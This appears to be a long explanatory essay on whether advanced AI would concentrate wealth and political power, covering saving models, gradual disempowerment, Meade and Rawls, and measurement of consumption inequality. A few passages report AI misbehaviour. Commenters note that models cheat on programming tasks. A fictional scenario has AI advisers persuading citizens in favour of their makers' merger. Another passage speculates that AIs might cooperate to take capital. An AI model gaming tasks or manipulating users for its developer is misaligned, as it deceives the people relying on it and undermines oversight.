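In the LessWrong discussion of *on owning galaxies*, one commenter defends the premise directly, arguing that AI may keep obeying its developer's document on how it should behave, which will probably require it to serve users and follow the law. Policymakers would then ask obedient AIs for advice, and money would survive, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Other commenters point out that current models still cheat on programming tasks despite such documents, and that a company could rewrite the document in its own favour.

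Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, wants AIs to own property. In an interview by Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues that this would make them more reluctant to undermine everyone else's. Zvi doubts that it would help humans for long, because AIs that invest better than people would end up with nearly all the capital even if they never broke a law, and might then cooperate to take the rest.

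These objections weaken the prediction that today's shareholders will own the future, but they do much less to suggest that ownership will be widely spread. If property law breaks down, the machines will belong to whoever can control them, who could be a smaller group than the shareholders. A commenter in the galaxies discussion quotes a scenario in which the stock market soars and billionaires become trillionaires, yet even the richest of them rank below the few people who control the AIs.

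### What would happen short of full automation

Wages keep the high savers in the example from eventually owning all the wealth. Suppose the low savers also earn all the wages in the economy and save half of them. If wages make up half of national income, the low savers' wealth grows by about 13 percent in the first year, against 9 percent for the high savers, so ownership spreads. The high savers' share of wealth rises only if wages fall below about 34 percent of national income. If wages stay at 20 percent of national income and the return on capital stays at 10 percent, the high savers' share of wealth climbs from 35 percent to about 69 percent and then stops. If wages stay at 5 percent, it stops at about 93 percent. The high savers end up with all the wealth only if wages fall to zero.

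Ownership could therefore become much more concentrated in the middle scenario that Albrecht considers likely, or under the reduced labour share that Imas accepts. Most households save much less than half of their wages, so to keep up they would need a larger labour share than the low savers in this example.

Other parts of the argument also hold without full automation. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Shares in firms that use AI well could rise in value for decades while people still work, which would widen the gap between shareholders and people who own part of a house. Founders and early employees can still get rich without inheriting anything, so the largest fortunes would change hands more often than in the model.

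The claims about permanence do require full or nearly full automation. For the past 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment that made their underused workers far more productive. If machines could run without workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with, apart from a few places with plenty of cheap energy. The same would be true of families. Someone who squanders an inheritance today can get a job and save again, and his children can do better than he did. Without wages, neither he nor his children could rebuild the fortune, so Trammell and Patel expect rich families to put more of their wealth into trusts that heirs cannot quickly spend.

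## The case that people can live well and lose their political say

If a few families and firms came to own nearly everything, everyone else could still outvote them, but voting makes little difference in a scenario Rose Hadshar described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, nobody has a job, and voters choose between handouts while a few oligarchs make the important decisions. Small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, increasingly by using AI systems from big technology companies. Those systems favour candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. The oligarchs also influence what people believe, for example about whether AI systems deserve rights.

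Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, but she points out that Russia also holds elections without having a democratic government. She thinks that if a small group of people with similar backgrounds decided everything, the future would be much worse than it could have been, even if a generous welfare state kept everyone comfortable.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call a comfortable loss of influence like this relative disempowerment. They argue that citizens keep a government on their side explicitly, by voting and protesting, and implicitly, because the government needs them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Hadshar's voters can still vote, but their government no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need has done more than elections to keep governments on citizens' side, and that people overlook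 it because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, no society can show whether elections alone would be enough.

### What a worker can withhold

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organization's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. Technology companies, for example, have offered engineers stock options, free meals and even a laundry service because they badly needed engineers and other companies wanted them too.

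A worker's bargaining power depends on how much it would cost to replace her. Suppose a junior analyst's work brings a firm $150,000 a year. If nobody else can do it, the firm loses that income when she leaves. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. Once the firm can buy that system, losing her costs it at most $10,000 a year. Her work is as useful as before, but she has lost most of her bargaining power. She also can no longer stop a project by refusing to work on it, and that power matters more for politics than her salary does.

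Workers' leverage might rise before it falls. Hadshar thinks manual work may be harder to automate than office work, so manual workers could become more valuable for a time. If AI did every job at a port except one, the few people doing that job could still close the port. They would lose this power only if AI improved until it could do their job too. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, share the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled for a few decades, the remaining workers could be in a very strong position.

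### Work that needs nobody's agreement

There have always been limits on how much labor money can buy. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money to spend on it, yet SpaceX is well ahead. The best engineers are hard to find, and many of them care about more than pay. Hadshar adds that people refuse some kinds of work, organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising and training more people takes a long time.

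Today someone with ten thousand times a teacher's savings can't get ten thousand times as much useful work done, because people are hard to find, persuade and manage. These limits would mostly disappear if AI could do the work, since a company could copy its best AI worker as many times as its computers allowed. The rich person might then come close. Hadshar therefore expects wealth and power to reinforce each other more strongly than they do now.

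Large projects have also needed the consent of many people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers could stop a project they found abhorrent if enough of them refused to take part. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need their consent. It could, for example, run a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress, offering tailored arguments, money and AI help with the next election. It could also use its AI workforce to help seize a government by force.

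Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that the oligarchs would stay in charge. In their account, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and officials rely on AI decisions too complex for anyone to review. Owners face similar pressure, because a firm that keeps people closely involved may lose to one that lets its AI systems decide. Much power could then pass to AI systems without any small group of people gaining it. If so, breaking up large fortunes would do little to restore people's political say.

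### Who pays for the government

A rentier state is funded mainly by income from a resource, such as oil, rather than by taxes on its people. Drago and Laine think AI could put many governments in this position. At present, a government that builds good schools gets some of the money back, because educated people earn more and pay more tax.

That incentive could shrink if AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A training programme that makes people 10 percent more productive brings in about $9 billion a year, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that. If AI companies instead supplied $90 billion and people $10 billion, the same programme would bring in about $1 billion. Drago and Laine use this reasoning to answer those who say that parents will always want human teachers.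 Parents may well want them, but the state will have less reason to pay for them.

In the average OECD country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. By contrast, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to move towards the Norwegian and Saudi figures.

Norway is a hopeful example because its people are rich and its democracy is healthy. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, which may explain why its institutions survived the oil wealth. Hadshar offers a less comforting explanation, that Norway has depended on oil much less than the Gulf states have. If AI ended up providing nearly all of a government's revenue, we could learn little from Norway's experience. Historical evidence on oil and democracy can help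 us choose between these explanations, but it comes from countries that still needed workers.

Drago and Laine go further than Hadshar and expect governments to cut public spending drastically, leaving most people unable to support themselves. The loss of tax revenue alone is not enough reason to expect this, because a government that no longer profits from educating its citizens may still need their votes. Drago and Laine give this need for votes as the other reason powerful organizations care about people. It is plausible that people would live comfortably, because a government could buy their votes with a small part of an enormous income.

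The podcast's host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that unemployed and retired people contribute little to the economy, but they still vote, and governments still look after them. She suggested that people in democracies have come to believe that everyone deserves a say, whatever they produce. Hadshar agreed that such values matter but did not want to rely on them. Most of the world's people do not live in democracies, rich countries give little aid to the poor abroad, and beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Qureshi found a slow erosion easier to believe, in which leaders a generation or more later wonder why they should keep listening to people who contribute nothing.

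Pensioners are good evidence for Qureshi's side, since they do little paid work and politicians still court them. But they vote alongside workers who expect to retire and whose labour the state needs now. If nobody worked, voters would have no such allies.

### Meade and Rawls on ownership

The British economist James Meade worried about the same thing six decades ago. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he argued that automation could greatly raise output per worker while lowering the value of what one more worker adds. Competitive wages follow the value of that extra worker, so most of the gain would go to owners. He used figures for Britain in 1959, when the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes received about 66 percent of income from property and 17 percent of income from work. If q is the fraction of national income that goes to work, then

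top 5 percent's share of all income = 66% × (1 − q) + 17% × q

With q at 85 percent, roughly where Meade put it, they received 24 percent of all income. At 75 percent they would receive 29 percent, and at 25 percent they would receive 54 percent, even if property were no more concentrated than before. Meade thought the extreme case hideous. He called it the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few multimillionaires own the automated industries and many other people work as their butlers and kitchen maids.

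Meade argued that high minimum wages would protect some workers but leave others unemployed or competing for worse jobs. He thought a welfare state that taxed the rich to support the poor would do better, because wages could stay low enough for everyone to find work. But he objected to relying on it because very steep income taxes would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and because equal incomes would still leave property in a few hands.

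Meade thought this second problem would matter even if nobody were poor. A man with property, he wrote, can "snap his fingers at those on whom he must rely for an income", including public officials. Without property, a man must keep qualifying for his income from an employer or the state.

The two households described earlier each spend $120,000 a year, but only the one that owns $10 million can risk angering the authorities. In Hadshar's scenario, there are no employers left to turn to, so people without property depend entirely on the state.

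Meade therefore preferred what he called a property-owning democracy, in which everyone owns a moderate amount of capital and works partly by choice. Specialists in investment trusts would pick the investments. This would give people security, but not necessarily control rights over the firms they partly owned, and it would protect them only while the government respected property law.

The American philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's term. He held that political liberties must have a fair value, which roughly means that equally able and motivated citizens should have about the same chance to influence politics, whatever their class. He thought welfare-state capitalism failed this test even when it guaranteed everyone a decent minimum. In a passage quoted in the blog post *A property-owning democracy* (2010), he complains that it lets a small class have "a near monopoly of the means of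 production", which gives that class control of the economy and, through it, much of political life. Rawls wanted to spread capital and education widely from the start, so that governments would have less to correct later.

The philosopher Martin O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009), thinks Rawls was too quick to conclude that concentrated economic power brings political power. Like defenders of the consumption view, O'Neill argues that rules on political money could keep wealth out of politics even if ownership stayed concentrated. Rawls recommended such rules elsewhere, and he gave no evidence about how politics works to show that they must fail.

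O'Neill still agrees with Rawls that ownership should be spread, but for a different reason. He imagines a country where a small elite makes all the investment decisions and the government then equalizes everyone's income. The elite still decides which jobs exist and how people work, and the rest may come to see themselves as inferior. Payments made afterwards can't fix either problem. In an automated economy, the elite would also decide which AI systems to build and who could use them.

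O'Neill's point about political money is harder to apply to a world with advanced AI. He had in mind countries whose governments depended on a working population and had their own reasons to keep the rich in check. The mechanisms that worry Hadshar would weaken governments' reasons to write and enforce rules that keep money out of politics.

### The power to disrupt

According to one popular account, associated with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, democracy spread because industry brought together masses of workers who could easily organize. On this view, people will lose their political power once their work is no longer needed. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may be widely spread even when productive power is not. For example, AI might let a disgruntled worker make a dangerous virus and demand $100,000 a year not to release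 it. This is illegal, but they regard the law as a political choice. They hope that, with some imagination, people could design a system in which everyone has enough power to demand a say but not enough to cripple the world.

Drago and Laine cite research showing that most of the Gulf monarchies built welfare states under credible threats of revolt. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos ruled as an autocrat but provided hospitals and schools, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The threat of revolt may have brought Omanis comfort without much political say, which is the outcome that worries Hadshar.

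Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect people from AI-rich governments. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect their people, and could return to repression whenever the danger passed. AI surveillance could also detect most uprisings early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat the rest. Earlier weapons have both concentrated power and spread it. Bronze was scarce and favoured a small warrior elite, while iron was plentiful enough to arm whole populations. Nobody knows yet whether AI will concentrate power as bronze did or spread it as iron did.

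Even if the power to destroy did spread widely, it would be a poor substitute for a strike. A strike, like a vote, carries more weight as more people join, whereas a virus gives one fanatic as much leverage as a million citizens. Most voters would want the government to take that power away, and a government that succeeded would also have the surveillance needed to stop peaceful protest. Trammell and Patel don't explain how to build a system that avoids this problem, though they show that people can lose their economic leverage without losing every kind of leverage.

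Their stronger reply is that full automation should make redistribution easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses. If machines did that work, this reason would mostly disappear. People also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so voters might accept taxing it heavily without weakening respect for personal rights in general.

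Nobody in this debate disputes that a working democracy could make its citizens rich. Hadshar asks whether the democracy would keep working, which Trammell and Patel treat as a condition. Ordinary people probably have the best chance of winning a share of the capital while employers and governments still need them. Hadshar similarly suggests that people could use the period when manual workers may be unusually valuable to strengthen their institutions. Trammell and Patel also warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default, and like Meade, they want to spread capital itself and not only the income from it.

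### Cheap AI for citizens

AI could also make ordinary citizens more powerful. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that if companies keep competing, everyone may have access to better and better models, which could narrow differences in what people can do. AI might also make it easier to collect people's views on particular decisions, which would allow more direct democracy. Qureshi suggested that cheap fact-checking tools could help everyone understand what is going on and resist propaganda.

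Hadshar shares much of this hope and expects AI to make finding the truth cheaper and easier. But she doubts that ordinary people will keep up with the most powerful. Governments and large companies have far more data, they may keep the best models for themselves, and they can put millions of copies to work on a question, while a citizen can use only a few.

How much this gap matters depends on what the citizen is trying to do. An AI good enough to read a thousand-page bill can tell a citizen what is in it, even if a lobbyist has a better one. The gap matters a great deal if the citizen wants to change the bill, because the citizen is then competing with the lobbyist.

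An adviser is also useful only if it works for the person asking. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people better at their jobs in the near term and, later, AI that answers to individual users. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future without such AI, in which the US president proposes blocking a merger between two leading AI companies. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the proposal. Most of the advisers run on those two companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal is then quietly dropped.

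## Whether consumption has stayed more equal than income and wealth

Economists disagree about whether consumption inequality in the United States has risen as fast as income inequality since 1980. Most of them use the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which government interviewers ask several thousand households what they bought over the previous three months. People forget or leave out many purchases, and the dispute is largely about how to correct for that.

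Krueger and Perri (2006), in *Does Income Inequality Lead to Consumption Inequality?*, used this survey for 1980 to 2003. They measured income as after-tax earnings plus government benefits. They measured consumption as spending on everyday goods and services plus the estimated value households get from the homes and cars they already own. For example, they counted a family with a $32,000 car as consuming $1,000 of it each quarter.

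The Gini coefficient rose from 0.30 to about 0.37 for income but only from 0.23 to 0.26 for consumption. Krueger and Perri also used the 90/10 ratio, which divides the income or consumption of the household that ranks above 90 percent of the others by that of the household that ranks above only 10 percent. This ratio rose from 4.2 to over 6 for income and from 2.9 to about 3.4 for consumption.

Between people with different levels of education or experience, consumption gaps widened about as much as income gaps. Consumption inequality grew less than income inequality because, among people with similar backgrounds, incomes spread apart much more than consumption did. Krueger and Perri argue that many of these income differences were temporary, so people could cover them by saving and borrowing. They add that less steady incomes may have made borrowing easier. Losing access to credit hurts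 more when income is volatile, so borrowers have a stronger reason to repay and lenders can safely lend more.

Krueger and Perri also noticed that households in the survey reported no growth in spending on nondurable goods, such as food and clothes, although the national accounts showed significant growth. They thought people might be leaving out more and more of their spending.

### Working backwards from luxuries

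*Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?* (Aguiar and Bils, 2013) starts from this problem. Excluding health care, spending in the survey fell from 86 percent of the national total in 1980–82 to 66 percent in 2008–10.

If every household left out the same fraction of its spending, comparisons between rich and poor would still be accurate. Aguiar and Bils tested this by raising everyone's reported spending by 24 percent, enough to match the fall in the national saving rate. This implied that the saving rate of low-income households fell from −23 percent of income to −59 percent, while that of high-income households hardly changed. But when asked directly, both groups reported saving close to zero in both periods. Aguiar and Bils concluded that high-income households were probably leaving out a larger share of their spending than others.

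Their solution was to look at what people buy instead of how much they spend in total. As households get richer, they spend more on everything, but their spending on luxuries grows fastest. When a household's total spending rises by 1 percent, its spending on entertainment rises by about 1.74 percent and its spending on food at home by about 0.37 percent. So if entertainment grows faster than food in a household's budget, its total spending must have grown, by roughly

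growth in total spending = (growth in entertainment − growth in food) ÷ (1.74 − 0.37)

Between 1980–82 and 2008–10, high-income households reported that their entertainment spending grew 25 percent relative to food. Dividing by 1.37 gives an 18 percent rise in their total spending. For low-income households entertainment fell 40 percent relative to food, which gives a 29 percent fall. The gap between the two groups therefore grew by 47 points. (These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small. A rise of 47 points means that the ratio between the groups grew by about 60 percent.)

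The method removes two kinds of error. A rich family that reports only 70 percent of everything it buys still reports the right ratio of entertainment to food. And if all families increasingly forget to report cinema tickets, the 18 and the −29 are too low by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error. The method fails if rich and poor families forget different things. It understates the rise in inequality if rich families increasingly forget luxuries in particular, and overstates it if they increasingly forget groceries.

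Because an estimate based on two goods is unreliable, Aguiar and Bils used 20 categories covering nearly all spending. They compared households between the 80th and 95th percentiles of income with those between the 5th and 20th. The after-tax income gap between these groups grew by about 34 points from 1980–82 to 2008–10. The gap in total reported spending grew by only 11 points, but the luxury method gave an estimate of about 31 for the growth in the consumption gap. The American Economic Association's *As incomes become more unequal, are standards of living diverging too?* (2015) gives a similar figure, more than 30 percent, for the final version of the paper.

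### The dispute over small categories

*Consumption and Income Inequality in the United States since the 1960s* (Meyer and Sullivan, 2023) dealt with the same errors by using only the kinds of spending that people report well: groceries, rent, utilities, gasoline, and the value of living in a home or driving a car that the household owns. In 2010 the survey picked up at least 95 percent of national spending on rent and utilities but only 51 percent of spending on restaurant meals, 32 percent on clothing and 22 percent on alcohol.

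Between the early 1960s and 2017, the 90/10 ratio for after-tax income rose by 25 percent, while the ratio for well-reported consumption rose by 9.5 percent. Much of the difference arose in the 1980s, when the income ratio rose by 26 percent and the consumption ratio by 5 percent. After 2005, income inequality rose while consumption inequality fell.

A basket of groceries, rent and cars could miss rising inequality if richer households spend a smaller share of their money on it. Meyer and Sullivan found that they did, though only slightly. A 1 percent increase in total spending went with a 0.93 percent increase in spending on the basket in 1980 and a 0.81 percent increase in 1988. Without groceries, the figures were 1.17 and 0.97 percent, so true consumption inequality should lie roughly between the results for the two baskets. The consumption ratio for the basket without groceries fell by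 9 percent over the five decades.

They then applied Aguiar and Bils's method to different sets of categories. After-tax income inequality rose by about 34 points on the same comparison.

| Categories included | Share of spending covered | Change in consumption inequality, 1980–82 to 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven well-reported categories | 74% | −6 points |
| All categories that at least 90% of households buy | 83% | 0 |
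| Thirteen largest categories | 92% | +13 |
| The same plus domestic help and childcare | 93% | +27 |
| The same plus education | 95% | +35 |
| All categories | 100% | +43 |

Domestic help, childcare and education make up less than 3 percent of spending, yet adding them raises the estimate from 13 to 35 points. More than 40 percent of households report buying no domestic help or childcare, and 60 percent report no spending on education. Aguiar and Bils had to approximate for these households because their method uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. Meyer and Sullivan conclude that a few small and badly measured categories produced the result.

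The objection is strong, but it doesn't settle the matter. The last row of the table counts every category equally. Aguiar and Bils had also weighted each category by its share of national spending, to check whether small categories were driving the result, and got 31 points. The disputed categories are also among the clearest luxuries in the data. Spending on nannies and private schools helps show whether rich households have pulled away, and a study of rent and groceries would miss it. The estimates in the table are imprecise, with standard errors of about 8 to 11 points.

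Both studies find that the consumption gap between middle-income and low-income households changed little. Only 2 of Aguiar and Bils's 31 points come from a widening of this gap, and Meyer and Sullivan find that the corresponding ratio for consumption fell by 3 percent. The studies' disagreement is therefore about how far well-off households have moved away from the middle. Neither study covers the very rich, since Aguiar and Bils left out the top 5 percent of incomes and Meyer and Sullivan did not look above the 90th percentile.

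Meyer and Sullivan also question the income figures, because low-income households leave out a large and growing part of their government benefits in surveys and so look poorer than they are. Meyer and Sullivan doubt that easier credit, the explanation Krueger and Perri favoured, can account for much of the difference between income and consumption at the bottom. In 2016 the lowest-income fifth of households had an average credit card balance of $624, and 71 percent of them owed nothing on cards.

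### The official estimates

Since December 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published estimates of how unequally Americans consume. It starts from the same survey, adds things that others pay for on a household's behalf, such as employers' health insurance contributions, and scales the totals up to match the national accounts. To compare households of different sizes, it divides each household's spending by the square root of the number of people, so a family of four needs twice as much as a person living alone to count as equally well off.

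*A Distributional Approach to US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2024) gives a Gini coefficient for consumption between 0.31 and 0.33 for each year from 2017 to 2021. The bottom fifth of households accounted for about 9 percent of spending and the top fifth for about 40 percent. In December 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its methods, which lowered the 2022 figure from 0.325 to 0.314 (Garner, Martin and colleagues, *Summary of Methodology Changes*). The March 2025 release on its *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* page extends the series to 2023, which is too early to show much effect from AI.

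These figures depend heavily on estimation. Households' own answers make up only 48 to 62 percent of the spending that the Bureau assigns to each tenth of the population. The Bureau also assumes that the survey misses some high spending, so it replaces the totals of the top 5 percent with values from a Pareto distribution, a formula that often describes the richest part of a population well. The Bureau uses a shape parameter of 2, which means that a quarter of these households are assigned more than twice the cutoff for the top 5 percent, and 1 in 100 more than ten times the cutoff. This adjustment accounts for about 17 percent of the top tenth's spending.

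The Bureau chose the setting partly by judgement and uses the same one every year. If the very richest households began to spend far more than other rich households, the official Gini would hardly change. It is therefore a poor guide to spending by the people AI might enrich most.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) publishes a separate official series for income, and in June it released provisional figures for 2024 and experimental ones for 2025. Equitable Growth (2026), a think tank that tracks inequality, reports that the income of the lowest fifth of households grew by 1.5 percent after inflation in 2025, compared with 2.1 percent for all households. It also reports that the top tenth's share of income in 2024 was at its highest recorded level since 2000.

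### Who saves

Gindelsky and Martin (2024), in *The Polarization of Personal Saving*, combined the official series on household income and spending to estimate who was building up wealth from 2004 to 2022. No survey covers both in enough detail, so they took incomes from one survey and gave each household the spending of a similar household in another.

Americans overall saved only 3 percent of their disposable income in 2022. Gindelsky and Martin estimate that the top 1 percent of households by income saved 83 percent, while the bottom tenth spent $222 for every $100 of disposable income, a saving rate of −122 percent. Saving was negative for the whole bottom half of the distribution.

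Taken literally, the first number would mean that millions of poor households draw more than their annual income from their wealth every year. They don't have that much wealth. Meyer and Sullivan found that three quarters of the lowest-income fifth had no more than $1,540 in cash and similar assets. Some households in the bottom tenth are retired people drawing on their pensions, which the national accounts do not count as income. Some are students whose parents support them. Others have had one bad year and will earn more in the next.

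Gindelsky and Martin tested several of these explanations. About 4.4 percent of households rank in the lowest fifth by income but in the middle or higher by spending. Leaving out the elderly, students, people with retirement income and people with business losses lowered that share only to a little over 3 percent. In the spending survey, households with very low incomes and very high spending were seven times as likely to include a university graduate as households low on both, and three times as likely to own their home. Gindelsky and Martin think much of these households' income is probably missing from the data. If the bottom tenth received twice its recorded income, its saving rate would be −11 percent instead of −122 percent.

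The spending figure for the top 1 percent is also uncertain, though it matters less to the conclusion. In 2017 these households had an average disposable income of about $1.3 million and spent about $222,000. That is less than the $245,000 average for the top 5 percent, which is hard to believe. The likely cause is that Gindelsky and Martin drew each household's spending from others in the same tenth of incomes, and most households in the top tenth are much less rich than the top 1 percent. Even if the top 1 percent had spent twice as much, they would still have saved about two thirds of their income.

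The study therefore gives good evidence that the richest households add to their wealth every year and much weaker evidence that the poorest are losing theirs. It does not estimate wealth itself, and its income figures leave out gains from rising share prices. An earlier calculation by Fisher and others included such gains, along with retirement income, and still found that the bottom two fifths spent more than their income.

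The official series show no growing gap between income inequality and consumption inequality from 2004 to 2022. The Gini coefficient fell by 0.017 for disposable income and by 0.010 for spending. Much of the evidence that consumption stayed more equal comes from the 1980s.

### Prices that rise faster for the poor

All of these comparisons treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. But if rents rise 10 percent and other prices stay the same, a household that spends half its money on rent faces 5 percent inflation, while one that spends a tenth faces 1 percent.

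Martin, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Personal Consumption Expenditure Price Indexes*, calculated separate inflation rates for each tenth of households, ranked by spending. From 2000 to 2022, prices rose an average of 2.26 percent a year for the lowest tenth, 1.94 percent for the second-highest and 2.13 percent for the highest. The rate was higher for the highest tenth than for the second-highest partly because the highest tenth uses a lot of financial services, whose prices rose quickly. Statisticians have to estimate prices for many of these services because banks don't charge for them directly. Without such estimated items, inflation was 0.48 percentage points a year higher for the lowest tenth than for the highest.

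Small yearly differences add up. With one price index for everyone, the gap in real spending between the top and bottom tenths narrowed by 1.3 percent over the period, again leaving out those items. With a separate index for each group, it widened by 9.3 percent. The difference between these results is about as large as the rise in consumption inequality that Meyer and Sullivan found over five decades, and they did not adjust for price differences between groups.

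Even these indexes assume that rich and poor people pay the same price for the same thing, so they capture only differences in what people buy. They also leave out what people get free, such as internet search. Services that AI makes cheaper will likewise most help the households that spend the largest share of their money on them.

### Have consumption and wealth come apart?

Separate Gini coefficients for income, consumption and wealth don't show whether the same households rank high in all three. In one country, a single family might earn the most, spend the most and own the most. In another, a surgeon with student debt might earn the most, a retired couple own the most and a family with five children spend the most. Both countries could have the same three coefficients, even though economic advantage is more concentrated in the first.

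In *Inequality in 3-D*, Fisher, Johnson and colleagues (2018) measured income, consumption and wealth for the same American households, using 1989–2016 data from a Federal Reserve survey that makes a special effort to reach rich families. Inequality in a measure combining the three rose over that period. Gindelsky and Martin, summarizing later work by the same group, report that it rose faster than inequality in any one of the three, because many of the same households are at the top of each.

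*Inequality in 3D* (Johnson, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides using data up to about 2013, shows that wealth is more unequally distributed than income and that wealth inequality has risen more in recent years. If that is right, wealth inequality has also risen more than consumption inequality, however the dispute over luxuries is resolved, because even Aguiar and Bils estimate that consumption inequality has only kept pace with income inequality.

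Fisher, Johnson and colleagues (2016), however, followed the same people from 1999 to 2013 in *Inequality and Mobility Using Income, Consumption, and Wealth for the Same Individuals* and found that inequality in income, consumption and wealth rose by similar amounts. They also found that wealth increasingly protected people from changes in income, an advantage that a single year's consumption would not reveal.

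Some of the clearest evidence of divergence is in a table that Meyer and Sullivan use for another purpose. They divided households into fifths by the value of their homes and financial assets, after subtracting housing debt. In the well-reported categories, the top fifth consumed 2.03 times as much as the bottom fifth in 1991 and only 2.07 times as much in 2017, even after a long rise in share prices. Between those years, the top fifth pulled ahead while house and share prices were rising, then cut its consumption after 2006, when they fell.

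The differences are larger at the very top. Gaillard, Hellwig and others, in a 2023 study summarized by Gindelsky and Martin, estimated how quickly the number of people thins out towards the highest values of each measure. It thins out fastest for consumption, then for income from work, then for wealth, and slowest for income from capital. Pareto distributions can illustrate the effect, using example numbers rather than estimates. With a shape parameter of 2, the top 1 percent have 10 percent of the total and the top 0.01 percent have 1 percent. With a shape parameter of 1.5, where the number of people thins out more slowly, they have about 22 percent and 4.6 percent. The relative gap between the two cases grows towards the top, so consumption becomes a worse guide to wealth the richer people are.

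Consumption and wealth have already diverged to some extent, most of all among the very rich, whose consumption the surveys measure worst. But this happened while most households lived on wages, and the reasons may not apply in an economy with advanced AI. Savings and borrowing can cover a bad year but not a permanent loss of income. Krueger and Perri found that where income gaps were lasting, as between people with and without degrees, consumption gaps widened almost as much. If AI permanently lowered many people's wages, their consumption would probably fall too, unless falling prices or transfers made up the difference.

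## Who gained from free digital services, and who came to own them

Search engines, email, online maps and social media are the closest precedent for very cheap AI services. A billionaire and a bus driver use the same Google Search for free. Consumption surveys don't capture most of the bus driver's gain. The founders of the companies that provide these services are now among the richest people alive.

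Recorded spending can fall even when people get something better, as with the $5 legal advice. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, GDP fell when free apps like WhatsApp replaced paid texting. Advertisers pay for most free services, and national accountants treat advertising as a business cost, so it enters consumption only through the prices of the advertised goods. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) notes that the information sector has stayed at about 4 to 5 percent of GDP for four decades. Meanwhile, the average person in the United States and Britain came to spend almost 24 hours a week online.

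### Putting a price on a free service

Economists can value a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. Since the user pays nothing, the answer is an estimate of consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) ran many such experiments in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. People may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, so in some of the experiments participants received the money only if they went without the service. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Economists have since asked the same question about generative AI.

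The three economists relied on surveys for whole categories of services, such as all search engines. Church, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported the largest of the resulting figures, and the news site Pulse Live listed all eight.

| Category | Median payment wanted to give it up for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
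| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) that he found the search figure hard to believe. His doubt is reasonable, since the eight rows add up to over $32,000 a year, roughly the income of a typical American adult at the time. Nobody could pay that much for free services, but people can ask for any sum to give them up. An office worker who cannot do her job without a search engine might reasonably ask for a large part of her salary. The figures also don't fit together well, since $48 a month for Facebook alone is $576 a year, well above the $322 for all social media. The people surveyed about social media may have included many who hardly use it.

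### A survey in thirteen countries

The 2023 study is larger and more careful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, and weighted the answers to represent all Facebook users in each country. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to stop using Facebook for a month. Each answer had a 2 percent chance of being carried out, and Facebook could check whether the people it paid had stayed off the site.

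A user who refuses $40 to give up Facebook for a month must value that month at more than $40. One refusal gives only that lower limit, but researchers can use thousands of answers to different offers to estimate what share of people would refuse each amount. In this survey, 81 percent of people refused $5 and 24 percent refused $100. The researchers estimated the median value, the offer that half would refuse, at $31. That makes $372 a year per user, or $3.7 billion in a country with 10 million users.

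To value nine other services, the researchers showed people short lists and asked which item they would least and most like to give up. If the answers imply that losing Google Search is three times as bad as losing Facebook, a month of search is worth $93. People were least willing to give up Google Search, which ranked ahead of meeting friends in person. By this method, the ten services were worth $2.52 trillion a year to users in the 13 countries, or about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion of this.

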